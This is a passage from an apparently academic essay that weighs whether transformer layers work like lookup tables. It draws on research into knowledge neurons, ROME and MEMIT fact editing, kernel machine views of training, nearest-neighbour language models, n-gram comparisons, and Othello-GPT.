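Other researchers have tried to find and change specific facts stored in a model. If a model stores "the capital of Ireland is Dublin" as an entry, they should be able to find that entry and rewrite it without changing other facts.

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, tried this with BERT, using fill-in-the-blank sentences such as "The capital of Ireland is __". For each neuron in the feed-forward layers, they raised its coefficient in steps from zero to its actual value and added up the effect on the probability of the right answer. They kept the neurons that had a large effect across many phrasings of the same fact and called them knowledge neurons. They found about four per fact, partly because they had adjusted their thresholds until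 the average for each kind of fact was between two and five.

When Dai and colleagues set a fact's knowledge neurons to zero, the probability of the right answer fell by 29% on average, and doubling them raised it by 31%. Two facts of the same kind, such as two capitals, shared 1.2 of these neurons on average, while facts of different kinds shared almost none. To replace one answer with another, they subtracted the old answer's embedding from the neurons' values and added a multiple of the new answer's embedding. This made the new answer the model's first choice in 34% of cases, compared with none when they did the same to random neurons.

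Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, did much better with a method called ROME. They first located facts by causal tracing, which runs the model three times. In the first run, the model completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". In the second, random noise added to the embeddings of "The Space Needle" stops it from giving that answer. The third run repeats the second but restores one internal vector to its value from the first. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, that vector carried information the model needed.

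Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single vector, in a middle layer at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Feed-forward layers contributed up to 6.6 points at this position, and attention only 1.6. Meng and colleagues proposed that middle feed-forward layers retrieve a subject's properties at the last token of its name, and that attention later copies the relevant property to the end of the text.

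ROME edits a fact by changing the second matrix of one such layer. It doesn't treat single neurons as entries. Instead, the key k is the whole list of coefficients that the layer produces at the end of the subject's name, averaged over several contexts. The value v is the output that would make the model say, for example, that the Space Needle is in Paris, and ROME finds it by trial and adjustment. With W as the second matrix, arranged so that Wk is the layer's output, the edit is:

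new W = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ

The vector Λ points from the old output to the desired one, and C summarises which coefficients tend to occur together in ordinary text. For the input k, the new matrix returns exactly v. For any other input, the output shifts by Λ times that input's dot product with C⁻¹k. An unrelated input keeps its old output, while a similar one receives part of the change. The edit therefore changes entries across the matrix instead of overwriting a single cell, and it can affect neighbouring facts. Any matrix can serve as a memory of this kind, so the technique isn't limited to feed-forward layers. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applies ROME to Mamba, which isn't a transformer.

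Meng and colleagues tested ROME on 7,500 false statements. After the edit, GPT-2 XL gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one in practically every case, and in 96% of cases when they rephrased the prompt. For similar subjects that should not have changed, it gave the true answer the higher probability 75% of the time, compared with 78% before. Editing through knowledge neurons hardly worked. The false answer was more probable in 29% of cases, up from 22% with no edit. ROME's effects also reached beyond the edited sentence. When Meng and colleagues changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, the model wrote that he was known for inventing the first vaccine. It still described another physicist, Robert Millikan, as working in astronomy.

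MEMIT, a successor to ROME, makes thousands of edits at once by spreading them over several layers. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, used it to insert 10,000 false statements into GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. The edited model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one in 99% of cases, and in 89% when the prompt was rephrased. For neighbouring subjects, the share of cases in which the true answer was more probable fell from 84% to 74%. When they made the same 10,000 edits one after another with ROME, the new answer was more probable than the old one only half the time. ROME's performance had begun to decline at 32 edits.

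### Does an edit reveal where a fact was stored?

These successes are the best-known evidence that feed-forward layers store facts, and *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) calls the work on finding and editing facts strong empirical evidence. (MLP, for multi-layer perceptron, is another name for the feed-forward layer.) But a successful edit shows only that changing a layer changes the answer, and the original fact could have been stored somewhere else.

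Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J knew. If ROME works by rewriting a stored fact, it should work best at the layer where causal tracing finds that fact. At the layer ROME normally edits, the correlation between the tracing effect and editing success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in how well an edit worked, and adding the tracing result for each fact raised this to 94.8%. The results were broadly similar when they tried to erase or strengthen a fact instead of replacing it.

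Hase and colleagues explain their result by saying that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do". Each layer adds to the residual stream, so a strong enough addition at one layer can override what others contribute. Meng and colleagues had conjectured that any of the middle layers could store any fact, and Hase and colleagues accept that tracing reveals where information travels. But their result rules out using a successful edit to confirm where a fact is stored. This differs from a multiplication table, where correcting a misprint requires finding the right cell.

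Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, object instead that whatever the layers store doesn't amount to knowledge. They used the method of Dai and colleagues to find neurons in BERT for grammar as well as for facts. One neuron favoured "this" and "that", and another favoured "these" and "those". Switching these neurons off shifted the probabilities but reversed at most 5% of the model's choices. Switching off the plural neuron also made "scattered" less likely, although that word, which is common before plural nouns, is also grammatical before singular ones. Niu and colleagues concluded that the neuron tracks which words tend to occur together, not a rule of grammar.

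They also found that ROME's edits are narrow. After an edit that made Rome the capital of Canada, GPT-2 XL completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome" but still wrote that Ottawa is the capital of Canada. After another edit, it named a lawyer as the person to see about a toothache but a dentist as the person to see about "tooth pain". Someone who believed that Rome was Canada's capital would not still call Ottawa the capital. Niu and colleagues therefore say that the layers store "token expression patterns" instead of knowledge.

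This criticism makes the layers look more like a table. The error about Canada's capital doesn't spread, even to the reversed sentence, just as a misprint in a multiplication table leaves the other entries unchanged. But this conclusion depends on whether ROME changes the original entry. If ROME leaves the old fact in place and only overrides it, the narrowness of the edit is evidence about ROME, not about how the model originally stored the fact.

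Recent evidence suggests that this is what happens. Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, looked for a single set of weights that would undo many edits when zeroed. They chose the set using one group of edited facts and tested it on others. In three models, zeroing between 4.5% and 15.3% of the weights in an edited layer made the model prefer the original answer again for 68% to 82% of the test facts. The set was the same for every fact, so it couldn't have supplied the original answers, and the model must still have contained them. Holmov and colleagues traced the effect to attention. An edited layer writes an unusually strong signal into the residual stream, and later attention layers give it so much weight that the original fact no longer reaches the output.

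### What a thousand edits do to everything else

Repeated edits to feed-forward layers can damage other stored facts, whereas the entries of a lookup table can be changed independently. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reports that as edits accumulated one by one in GPT-J, both ROME and MEMIT increasingly disturbed neighbouring facts. The model also forgot earlier edits, and ROME lost almost three times as many as MEMIT.

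Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, found damage that doesn't show up on the usual tests. Anand made 1,000 edits to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, then asked it about unedited facts while supplying a correct document, an outdated one and a deliberately misleading one. Editing with MEMIT lowered the model's accuracy on these questions from 59% to 45%, but its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, only from 63% to 61%. Gentle fine-tuning, which adjusts weights by ordinary training, lowered accuracy almost as much and left the MMLU score unchanged, so the damage isn't limited to methods that treat layers as memories.

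Some combinations of model and method failed completely. Editing Mistral-7B with MEMIT reduced its exam score to 24%, about what guessing would achieve, even though the edits themselves still scored 100% when tested.

Anand also found that the damage came from the combined effect of MEMIT's changes to five layers of Qwen. Before editing, the model's preference for its remembered answer over a document's answer varied widely from fact to fact. Editing reduced this spread by 38%. Applying the changes to any one of the five layers alone had almost no effect on the spread, but undoing them in any one layer removed about half of the reduction.

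## Why almost any neural layer can be written as a key-value memory

Much of the resemblance between a feed-forward layer and a key-value memory comes from matrix multiplication, which every neural network uses. Even a simple geometric rule has keys and values if we write it as a matrix.

### A rotation as a memory with two rows

Take the rule that turns an arrow on a sheet of paper 90 degrees anticlockwise. A pair of numbers describes each arrow, saying how far it points to the right and how far up. The following memory carries out the rule:

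| Key | Value |
|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |

To rotate (3, 4), the memory takes its dot product with each key, which gives 3 and 4. It then adds 3 × (0, 1) to 4 × (−1, 0) and returns (−4, 3), the correct result. This works for every arrow, because every arrow is a mixture of the two keys, and rotating a mixture gives the same mixture of the rotated keys.

Two rows therefore produce outputs for infinitely many inputs. The memory has no entry for (3, 4) and doesn't store its output, (−4, 3). Changing either of the two stored values would change almost every output. The memory has only one of the four marks of a table, the single step from input to output.

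The choice of rows is also arbitrary, and it determines whether the rotation blends entries or retrieves a single one for a given arrow. The keys (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6), with the values (−0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, −0.8), give the same rotation. With these keys, the arrow (3, 4) has scores of 5 and 0, so the output (−4, 3) now comes from one row instead of two.

We can do the same with any matrix. *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model* (2020) treats a layer of an image-generating network as this kind of memory. If the keys have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, the memory returns every stored value without error. Otherwise, even the best matrix may return the values only approximately. Meng and colleagues, who built their editing method ROME on this idea, trace it to papers from 1972.

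### A layer as a memory of its own training

We chose the rows of the rotation by hand. *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber, 2022) takes them from a network's training instead. Its result applies to any linear layer (one that just multiplies its input by a matrix) and uses mathematics from the 1960s.

Suppose the layer starts with the matrix W₀. At step t of training it receives an input xₜ, and the training algorithm computes an error signal eₜ, a small change to the layer's output that would reduce the model's error. Gradient descent, the standard training method, then adds the matrix eₜxₜᵀ to the layer's weights. After T steps, the weights are:

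W = W₀ + e₁x₁ᵀ + … + e_T x_Tᵀ

Multiplying by a new input x turns each xₜᵀx into a dot product, so the layer's output is:

Wx = W₀x + (x₁·x)e₁ + … + (x_T·x)e_T

Apart from W₀x, this is attention without the softmax. The new input is the query, the training inputs are the keys and the error signals are the values. Irie and colleagues call this the layer's dual form. It is exact regardless of what the layer has learned.

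The values in this memory are corrections to the layer's output. *Key-value memory in the brain* (2025) describes linear layers as, in effect, memorising their errors. A multiplication table stores the answer 56 under 7 × 8, whereas the dual form stores something more like "a little higher than last time".

To see which training inputs matter for a given prediction, Irie and colleagues trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits and recorded every input to each layer, which gave 384,000 keys per layer, counting repeats. For one test image of a 6, some training images of 0 had weights as high as those of any 6, but the 6s had the largest total weight. Over the whole test set, these totals partly tracked the network's answers, including its mistakes. When the network answered correctly, the digit with the largest total matched its answer 75% of the time in the first layer and 85%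 in the last. When the network was wrong, that digit matched the mistaken answer 50% to 60% of the time and the true digit about 20%.

They also trained a network on digits and then on pictures of clothing, after which its accuracy on digits fell from 97% to 45%. The dual form still contains all the digit entries, and leaving the clothing entries out of the sum would restore the earlier network. Accuracy fell because the clothing entries interfere with the digit entries. For example, the network classified one image of a 1 as a 3 after the image strongly matched pictures of dresses, which had the label 3.

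When a small recurrent language model processed the word "principal" in "Her principal role was for combat", a sentence about a warship, it gave the most weight to similar training sentences about other warships. A sentence about the singer Nina Simone with a similar structure was not among the top matches. Irie and colleagues lacked the resources to repeat this with a large transformer. They point out that the weights show which training inputs a layer combines, but not how the combination becomes a meaningful answer.

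The network doesn't keep these entries. The digit network has about 1.3 million weights, while the recorded inputs contain roughly 920 million numbers. Training adds each entry to the same matrix and then discards it. Many other lists of entries would add up to the same matrix. Irie and colleagues had to record the inputs during training because their method can't extract them from a finished network.

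### Whole networks as kernel machines

Networks apply other functions between their linear layers, so the dual form describes only one layer at a time. Pedro Domingos made a similar claim about whole models in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine* (2020). A kernel machine compares a new input with every training example, multiplies each similarity by a coefficient for that example, and adds up the results. Kernel smoothing, the statistical counterpart of attention, is similar but takes a weighted average.

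Domingos measures similarity with gradients. The gradient for an input lists how much the model's output would change if each parameter changed slightly. Two inputs are similar if the same changes to the parameters would affect both outputs in the same way. Adding up this similarity over the whole of training gives what he calls the path kernel, K. He proved that if training proceeds in infinitely small steps, the finished model is:

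f(x) = b(x) + a₁(x)K(x, x₁) + … + a_N(x)K(x, x_N)

Here x₁ to x_N are the training examples and b(x) is the output of the untrained model. Domingos concluded that deep networks are approximately equivalent to a method that "simply memorizes the data and uses it directly for prediction".

The main objection is that the coefficients depend on the new input x, which they must not do in a kernel machine as Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2023) define it in *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models*. During training, both the model's error on an example and the example's similarity to x change. To get one coefficient per example, Domingos averages the errors, giving more weight to the moments when the example was more similar to x, so the coefficient depends on x. Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022), in *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, call the result "difficult to interpret".

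If the coefficients could depend on x in any way, the formula would fit every function. Even with a single training example, we could set b(x) to zero and a₁(x) to f(x)/K(x, x₁), provided the similarity is never zero. Domingos's theorem is not trivial, because its coefficients come from the errors the model made in training and so are not arbitrary. But it doesn't make the finished network a kernel machine in the usual sense.

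Others have repaired part of the claim. Courtois and colleagues note that the change in a model's output at each instant of training is exactly a kernel machine, even if the finished model is not. Bell and colleagues proved an exact result for training steps of ordinary size, with one kernel machine for each step. For classifiers trained with the usual loss function, these combine into a single kernel machine if the untrained model gives the same output for every input. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (Guo, He and Morel, 2026) extends the formula to the randomised training methods that engineers use, with an error that shrinks as the steps get smaller.

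None of these repairs shows that the model memorises its data. Domingos's theorem covers any smooth model trained by gradient descent, including a straight line fitted to points on a graph. The line keeps two numbers, its slope and its intercept, whether we fit it to ten points or ten million. We can write its predictions as a sum over all those points, but we can't recover the points from the two numbers.

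### The triviality argument

These results suggest an argument against drawing any conclusion about thought from the label "key-value memory":

1. A description that fits every layer, whatever the layer does, cannot distinguish thinking from lookup.
2. The description "key-value memory" fits nearly every layer.
3. So the description cannot distinguish thinking from lookup.

A few operations, such as those that rescale a vector to a standard length, don't fit the key-value description naturally. These exceptions matter little, because no one expects to find thought in them. Since the label fits almost any neural layer, it doesn't help critics show that a transformer resembles Blockhead or defenders show that it remembers as people do.

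A similar problem affects more elaborate descriptions. Researchers often say that a network carries out an algorithm if they can map its internal states onto the algorithm's steps, so that changing a state has the same effect as the corresponding change in the algorithm. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if the map can be arbitrarily complex, then under fairly weak assumptions any network can be mapped onto any algorithm. They even found perfect maps for language models with random weights, on a task those models cannot do. The problem goes away if the maps must be linear, so these descriptions can be informative when the allowed maps are restricted.

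Someone who calls a layer a key-value memory could make the same reply by adding that only a few keys are active at a time, that each key has a recognisable meaning, and that the memory's entries can change one at a time. This stronger description doesn't fit every layer. The rotation, for example, activates both keys for almost every arrow. The second premise is then false, but the claim is now informative because of the added conditions rather than the word "memory", and each condition needs its own evidence.

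### Testing the stronger description

The simplest way to check how many keys are active is to count the coefficients that are zero. *BitSparse* (2026) reports that about 93% were zero in Nemotron-H, an 8-billion-parameter model. In a small transformer, about 50% were zero at the start of training and the share soon rose to 82%, so training adds to the sparsity but doesn't produce all of it. Many current models use activation functions that rarely produce an exact zero. *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues, 2025) tested how much sparsity these models can tolerate and found that the potential for sparsity grows with model size.

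Inactive keys are only weak evidence of lookup, because if 7% of 10,000 keys are active, the layer still blends 700 values. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a stricter test, measuring how few keys Llama 3.1 8B needs for subject-verb agreement, as in "The parents are". They fixed every neuron outside a chosen set at its average activity and checked whether the model still preferred the right verb. Then they fixed the chosen neurons instead and checked whether the preference disappeared. A set of about 200 of the model's more than 450,000 neurons passed both tests almost perfectly.

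In the same experiment, Arora and colleagues needed about 100 times as many components when they described the computation by the numbers in the layers' outputs instead of by neurons. This is some evidence that the layers' rows are not arbitrary, unlike the rotation's. Arora and colleagues suggest that neurons are special because the layer applies its non-linear function to each coefficient separately. Choosing different keys would generally change what the layer computes, whereas the rotation stays the same whichever keys are used to write it.

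Testing whether keys have meanings requires a comparison with an untrained model. Geva and colleagues found a pattern for every key they examined, but people and language models can find patterns in almost anything. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) trained sparse autoencoders on ordinary language models and on copies with random weights. In many settings, a language model could explain the features of both about equally well. However, features in the random models mostly responded to one or a few tokens at every depth, while features in later layers of the trained models responded to a wider variety. A convincing test should therefore look for patterns that go beyond single words and that a random copy lacks.

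A key's meaning should also hold whenever the key is active, not just when it is most active. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found that a neuron's strongest activations usually have one clear meaning, about as often as a transcoder feature's do. When they included weaker activations, neurons did noticeably worse and often had several meanings.

Even so, their results strengthen the case that neurons are real units. Ye and colleagues had found few close matches between neurons and the features of a transcoder. With much larger transcoders and a looser standard of similarity, Shabalin and Piotrowski found counterparts for 93% of the neurons in a later layer of Gemma 3 4B, though early layers had far fewer matches. The transcoder features that matched neurons were also more likely to reappear when training started from a different random state.

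Changing entries one at a time is the hardest condition to meet. If we change the rotation's first value from (0, 1) to (0, 2), the memory still gives the right answer for (0, 1), but it now sends (3, 4) to (−4, 6) instead of (−4, 3). *Keys to Robust Edits* (2024) notes that, in general, a new query retrieves a weighted sum of the stored values, so an added entry can affect queries meant for other entries. In a language model, we want a change to affect some other queries, because a changed fact should still hold when the question is rephrased. An experiment therefore has to change one fact and test rephrasings of it, other facts about the same subject, and unrelated facts.

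Well-separated keys would make such changes easier. In the small transformer that *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) examines, prompts with the same answer had similar keys and values, while a quite different fact had a distinct pair. Ye and colleagues tested full-sized models with RAVEL, which measures whether one attribute of a thing, such as Japan's capital, can be changed without changing others, such as its continent. When they intervened on neurons in a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, the intended attribute changed in only about 1% of cases, so it means little that the other attributes stayed the same about 95% of the time. ROME does change the intended fact, but it can disturb neighbouring ones.

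## Answering new inputs from similar stored cases

Before electronic calculators, navigators and engineers multiplied large numbers using printed tables of logarithms. A four-figure table gives 0.3692 as the logarithm of 2.34 and 0.3711 as the logarithm of 2.35, but it has no row for 2.344. To find that logarithm, users interpolated between the two entries. They added four-tenths of the difference (0.4 × 0.0019) to 0.3692 and got 0.3700, which is correct to four decimal places.

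These users looked up two numbers and calculated a third. The table has no entry for 2.344 and doesn't store its logarithm, and finding it takes several steps. Of the four marks of a table, only the independence of the entries partly holds. A misprint in one row corrupts interpolated answers only between that row and its neighbours.

The method works because the rows are close together and logarithms change smoothly from one row to the next. With rows only for 2 and 3, it would give 0.3616, which is clearly wrong. A telephone directory also has closely packed entries, but nobody can find an unlisted number by averaging the numbers above and below the gap, because people with similar names don't have similar numbers. Stored cases help with a new input only if the inputs that count as similar have similar outputs.

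Exact retrieval, which Blockhead relies on, gives an answer only when the input is identical to a stored key. Nearest-neighbour retrieval gives the output stored under the most similar key, so it would answer 2.344 with 0.3692. Interpolation combines the outputs stored under several similar keys, as attention does with its softmax weights.

### Approximate retrieval and fuzzy hash tables

The n-gram model, which goes back to Claude Shannon, applies exact retrieval to language. It estimates the probability of the next word by counting in a collection of texts:

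P(next word) = (occurrences of the last n − 1 words followed by that word) / (occurrences of the last n − 1 words)

According to *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), this method should work perfectly if n could cover several pages and every reasonable sentence appeared many times in the collection. No collection is large enough, and in practice n can't go much above 4 or 5. Given "London is the biggest city in", a model with n = 3 uses only "city in", so its prediction can't depend on "London".

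Today's language models respond sensibly to long texts nobody has written before, so exact retrieval can't explain what they do. The strongest version of the lookup-table view says their retrieval is approximate. Kambhampati (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, called them "n-gram models on steroids" and compared them to giant memories whose contents need not be true. In the abstract for *Can LLMs Reason and Plan?*, a workshop talk at the machine-learning conference ICML, he urged his audience not to mistake approximate retrieval for reasoning or planning.

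Walid Saba compares language models to fuzzy hash tables, which offer a mechanism for answering new inputs from similar stored cases. A hash table is a lookup table that uses each key to compute where to store its entry. A fuzzy one puts inputs with shared features into the same bucket and gives them similar outputs. Yetman, who discusses the comparison, illustrates it with a toy English-French translator that sorts words by their pairs of adjacent letters. It has stored "cat" with *chat* and "kitten" with *chaton*. The new word "kitty" contains the pairs ki, it, tt and ty. Three of these also occur in "kitten" and none in "cat", so the translator correctly answers *chaton*.

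### Does sorting by features count as representation?

Yetman replies that Saba's proposal describes one way representation might work, and so is not an alternative to the view that language models represent things. On Yetman's account, an internal state represents a feature if it carries information about that feature, the system can use the information, using it makes the system's behaviour robust, and the state plays a causal role in that behaviour. The buckets of a fuzzy hash table plausibly meet these conditions. The translator compares a new word with stored representations of letter pairs and computes its answer from the match.

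An opponent can accept all this and concede little. If buckets of letter pairs are representations, then Blockhead would have them too if it were modified to answer an unforeseen remark with the reply stored for the most similarly spelled conversation. Few people who deny that Blockhead thinks would change their minds because of this modification. Yetman's position is still consistent, because it leaves open whether a model's representations amount to thought. But it also implies that finding representations in a model doesn't show that the model isn't a fuzzy table.

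Yetman's demand for robustness offers a better defence. The word "mitten" shares four of its five letter pairs with "kitten", more than "kitty" does, so the toy translator would also call a mitten a *chaton*. Its buckets group words by spelling, which is a poor guide to meaning. A translator that grouped "kitty" with "kitten" and "mitten" with "glove" would need features that reflect meaning. In whole sentences, those features depend on context, and working them out might take most of the effort of understanding the text. "Approximate retrieval" therefore covers both machines barely more sophisticated than Blockhead and machines that do almost all their work before they retrieve anything. To tell them apart, we need to know how a model determines what is similar to what.

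### Giving a transformer its training text back

In *Generalization through Memorization*, Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019) built a language model that explicitly looks up stored cases. They took a transformer with 247 million parameters, trained on 103 million tokens of Wikipedia, and ran it once more over the same text. For each token, they stored a key, which was the vector that entered the last feed-forward layer just before the model predicted the token, and a value, which was the token itself.

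To predict the next word of a new text, the system finds the 1,024 stored keys closest to the current vector. Each votes for its own word with a weight of e^(−d), where d is the squared distance, and the system scales the votes so that they add up to 1. It then mixes the result with the transformer's own prediction:

p(word) = λ p_neighbours(word) + (1 − λ) p_transformer(word)

A λ of 0.25 worked best on this text. One test passage, about the New Zealand rugby tour that Joseph Warbrick organised, broke off at "Having made a significant impact on the". The transformer gave the correct next word, "development", a probability of only 0.124. The training text contained a sentence about Warbrick's "lasting impact on the development" of the game, and the neighbours gave the word 0.998. With λ at 0.25, the mixture gives it about 0.34. Other stored sentences contained "impact on the", but they were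 about other subjects and received almost no weight.

Khandelwal and colleagues measured performance by perplexity. A perplexity of 16 means that a model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 16 equally likely words. The neighbours lowered perplexity from 18.65 to 16.12. In another experiment, a transformer trained on 100 million tokens had a perplexity of 19.59, and one trained on about 3 billion had 15.17. When the first model could look up similar cases in the 3 billion tokens without training on them, its perplexity fell to 13.73, lower than that of the model trained on them.

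This is good evidence that retrieval can predict text well, but it doesn't show that an ordinary transformer works by retrieval. If the transformer already retrieved its training cases, giving it access to them should hardly have helped. Khandelwal and colleagues also trained a transformer until it predicted every token of its training text perfectly. Its perplexity on new text was 28.59, against 17.96 for the ordinary version, and mixing the two models' predictions lowered the ordinary version's perplexity by only 0.1. So a transformer can memorise its training text, but this one's memorisation did little to help predict new text.

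The improvement depended on how similarity was measured. When Khandelwal and colleagues replaced the neighbours with an n-gram model, which matches exact words, perplexity improved by about 0.2 instead of 1.9. The neighbour lookup was simple, but it depended on the transformer because it compared vectors produced by 16 layers of attention and feed-forward computation.

*Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) later found that larger models gain less from neighbours. Adding neighbours lowered perplexity by 2.29 for the smallest standard GPT-2 model and by 0.80 for GPT-2 large, which has over six times as many parameters. Larger models may store more of the rare facts that neighbours supply, or they may predict them in some other way.

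Models sometimes memorise a passage by combining similar versions of it. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024), in *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models*, found that an altered copy of a passage in the training text can contribute up to 0.8 times as much to its memorisation as an exact copy. The effect depended mostly on shared wording rather than shared meaning. This is close to what Saba's comparison would predict, though the study concerns how models memorise passages, not how they answer new questions.

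### How often word counts match a transformer

Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, tested how closely counts from the training text can reproduce a transformer's predictions. His 378 rules extend the n-gram model. Each rule uses up to seven preceding tokens, and it keeps each token, ignores it, or replaces it with a wildcard. After "the tired dog", for example, one rule counts what followed exactly those words, and another counts what followed "the", any word at all, and "dog".

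For each prediction, Nguyen chose the rule whose probabilities came closest to the transformer's. The chosen rule had the same top word as the transformer 79% of the time on new children's stories, and 68% of the time on new Wikipedia text with a larger model.

These figures support the table view less strongly than they appear to, because Nguyen chose each rule after seeing the transformer's answer, and a table would have to find its entry without the answer. He also tried a single fixed rule, which uses the longest run of preceding tokens, up to seven, that occurs in the training text. It matched the transformer's top word 57% of the time on the stories and 44% on Wikipedia. Most of the gap between these results and the earlier figures comes from choosing a suitable rule for each case. Nguyen, who calls his rules descriptions rather than explanations, doesn't explain how the transformer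 might do that.

With enough rules, one would match whatever word the transformer ranked first by luck, so Nguyen also compared the full sets of probabilities. Even the closest rule placed about 27% of the probability on different words than the transformer did for the stories, and about 39% for Wikipedia. He thinks the best models clearly go well beyond such rules, because writing a rhyming poem about mathematics on request takes more than matching tokens.

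Some evidence suggests that transformers contain mechanisms of this kind. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) cites work by Voita and colleagues, who found neurons that respond to only a few specific n-grams, and found more of them in larger models. It also cites many studies in which models' predictions follow n-gram probabilities closely, especially early in training. In Nguyen's experiments, predictions shifted later in training from n-gram rules that use few tokens towards those that use more.

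Following n-gram statistics doesn't make a system a lookup table, since people seem to follow them too. Michaelov and Levy (2026), in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, found that the models whose predictions most resemble n-gram probabilities are the best at predicting how long people's eyes rest on words. They propose that simple n-gram statistics shape reading time.

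### Othello and rotated colours

Yetman's main evidence against the table view comes from tests on inputs outside the training data. Li and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on millions of transcripts of the board game Othello. Each transcript was a list of squares, such as A4, E6 and B3, and the model never received the rules or a picture of the board. It chose a legal move 99.99% of the time when continuing new games. The researchers then retrained it without a quarter of the game tree, the branching set of possible games. It still chose legal moves 99.98% of the time on games drawn from the whole tree.

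Exact retrieval can't explain the model's performance even with the full training set. There are nearly 2 billion ways to play the first 12 moves, so most new games soon depart from every transcript in a training set of millions. The result with a quarter of the possible games removed is harder to explain by approximate retrieval, but doesn't rule it out. A move in Othello is legal if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. That depends on only a few lines of squares, and the remaining training games surely included similar lines.

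Othello transcripts list moves but don't show the lines of discs on the board. Trapped discs change colour, so a single different move early on can alter much of the board, and two transcripts with nearly the same moves may allow different replies. To retrieve stored cases with similar lines, the model must first work out which discs occupy those lines. Li and colleagues found that they could read the state of the board from the model's internal vectors, and that altering the state represented there changed the moves the model predicted.

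Later work has supported this finding and complicated it. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) showed that the board is simple to read from the vectors if each disc is labelled by whether it belongs to the player about to move, instead of by colour. In *OthelloGPT Learned a Bag of Heuristics* (2024), Lin and colleagues argued that the model tracks the board with many separate rules, each covering a small part of it. On this account the model does compute the board, but each rule it uses looks rather like a table entry.

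Patel and Pavlick (2022) tested whether a GPT model knew how colours relate to one another. They gave it 60 examples from a limited part of the spectrum, each pairing a colour name with its RGB code, which specifies amounts of red, green and blue. It then had to name colours from a different part of the spectrum. The right name was among its top three answers 34% of the time. When they rotated the whole colour space, so that every name had a new code but the distances and directions between colours stayed the same, the score was 36%. When they paired codes and names at random, it fell to 13%.

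A model that had memorised codes from the web would have failed the rotated test, since the old codes were now wrong. Copying the name of the nearest example in the prompt wouldn't have worked either, because the examples came from another part of the spectrum. The model seems to have combined learned relations between colours with the shift shown in the examples. It still missed nearly two-thirds of the time, although Patel and Pavlick accepted only exact names and so would have marked "wine" wrong for dark red. Marjieh and colleagues later found that larger GPT models rate the similarity of colours in a way that reproduces the colour wheel. This supports the view that models learn the relations, but it doesn't show that they can apply them after a rotation.

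Yetman thinks these results make the table view implausible for the tasks tested, but warns that behaviour alone can't settle whether it is wrong. If Maha reaches her children's school by a route she has never taken, she may have used a map, tried every road, or turned right at every junction and been lucky with the layout of the town. We can't tell which from her arrival alone. Researchers could look inside the Othello model, so the evidence for it is stronger than the score for legal moves alone.

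### What lies between the stored cases?

*Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) argues that neural networks almost never interpolate, on a common definition of the word. Critics sometimes say that networks "only interpolate", meaning that they can only fill gaps between the examples they learned from. By the definition in the paper, a model interpolates when a new input lies in the convex hull of the training inputs, so that some weighted average of them equals the new input. For example, 2.344 lies between 2.34 and 2.35, and in two dimensions a point inside a triangle lies between its corners.

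When inputs have many dimensions, a new input almost always falls outside the convex hull of the stored cases. If an estate agent has records of 1,000 houses, a new house has a 99.8% chance of falling within the recorded range on a single feature, such as floor area. With 1,000 unrelated features, the chance that it falls within the range on all of them is about 14%. Lying in the convex hull is even less likely, because the house must also fall within the recorded range on every weighted mixture of features.

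The number of stored cases needed for their convex hull to contain a new point grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. If points are spread evenly through a ball with d dimensions, a new point almost certainly lies outside the hull when there are fewer than about 2^(d/2)/d stored points, which is about 11 trillion for 100 dimensions. Real data may lie on a curved surface with far fewer dimensions, but this reduces the number needed only if the surface fits into a flat space with few dimensions. Balestriero and colleagues found that new images usually lay outside the hull of the training images in standard datasets.

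On this definition, language models extrapolate nearly all the time. But so does even the simplest nearest-neighbour lookup, which answers any input, however far it lies from the stored ones. Because the argument only concerns where inputs lie, it refutes the claim that networks only interpolate in the geometric sense, but it doesn't show that they do something better than retrieval. For the comparison with tables, "interpolating" should mean combining stored answers, which an attention head does even when its query lies far outside the convex hull of its keys.

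### An algorithm that nobody had stored

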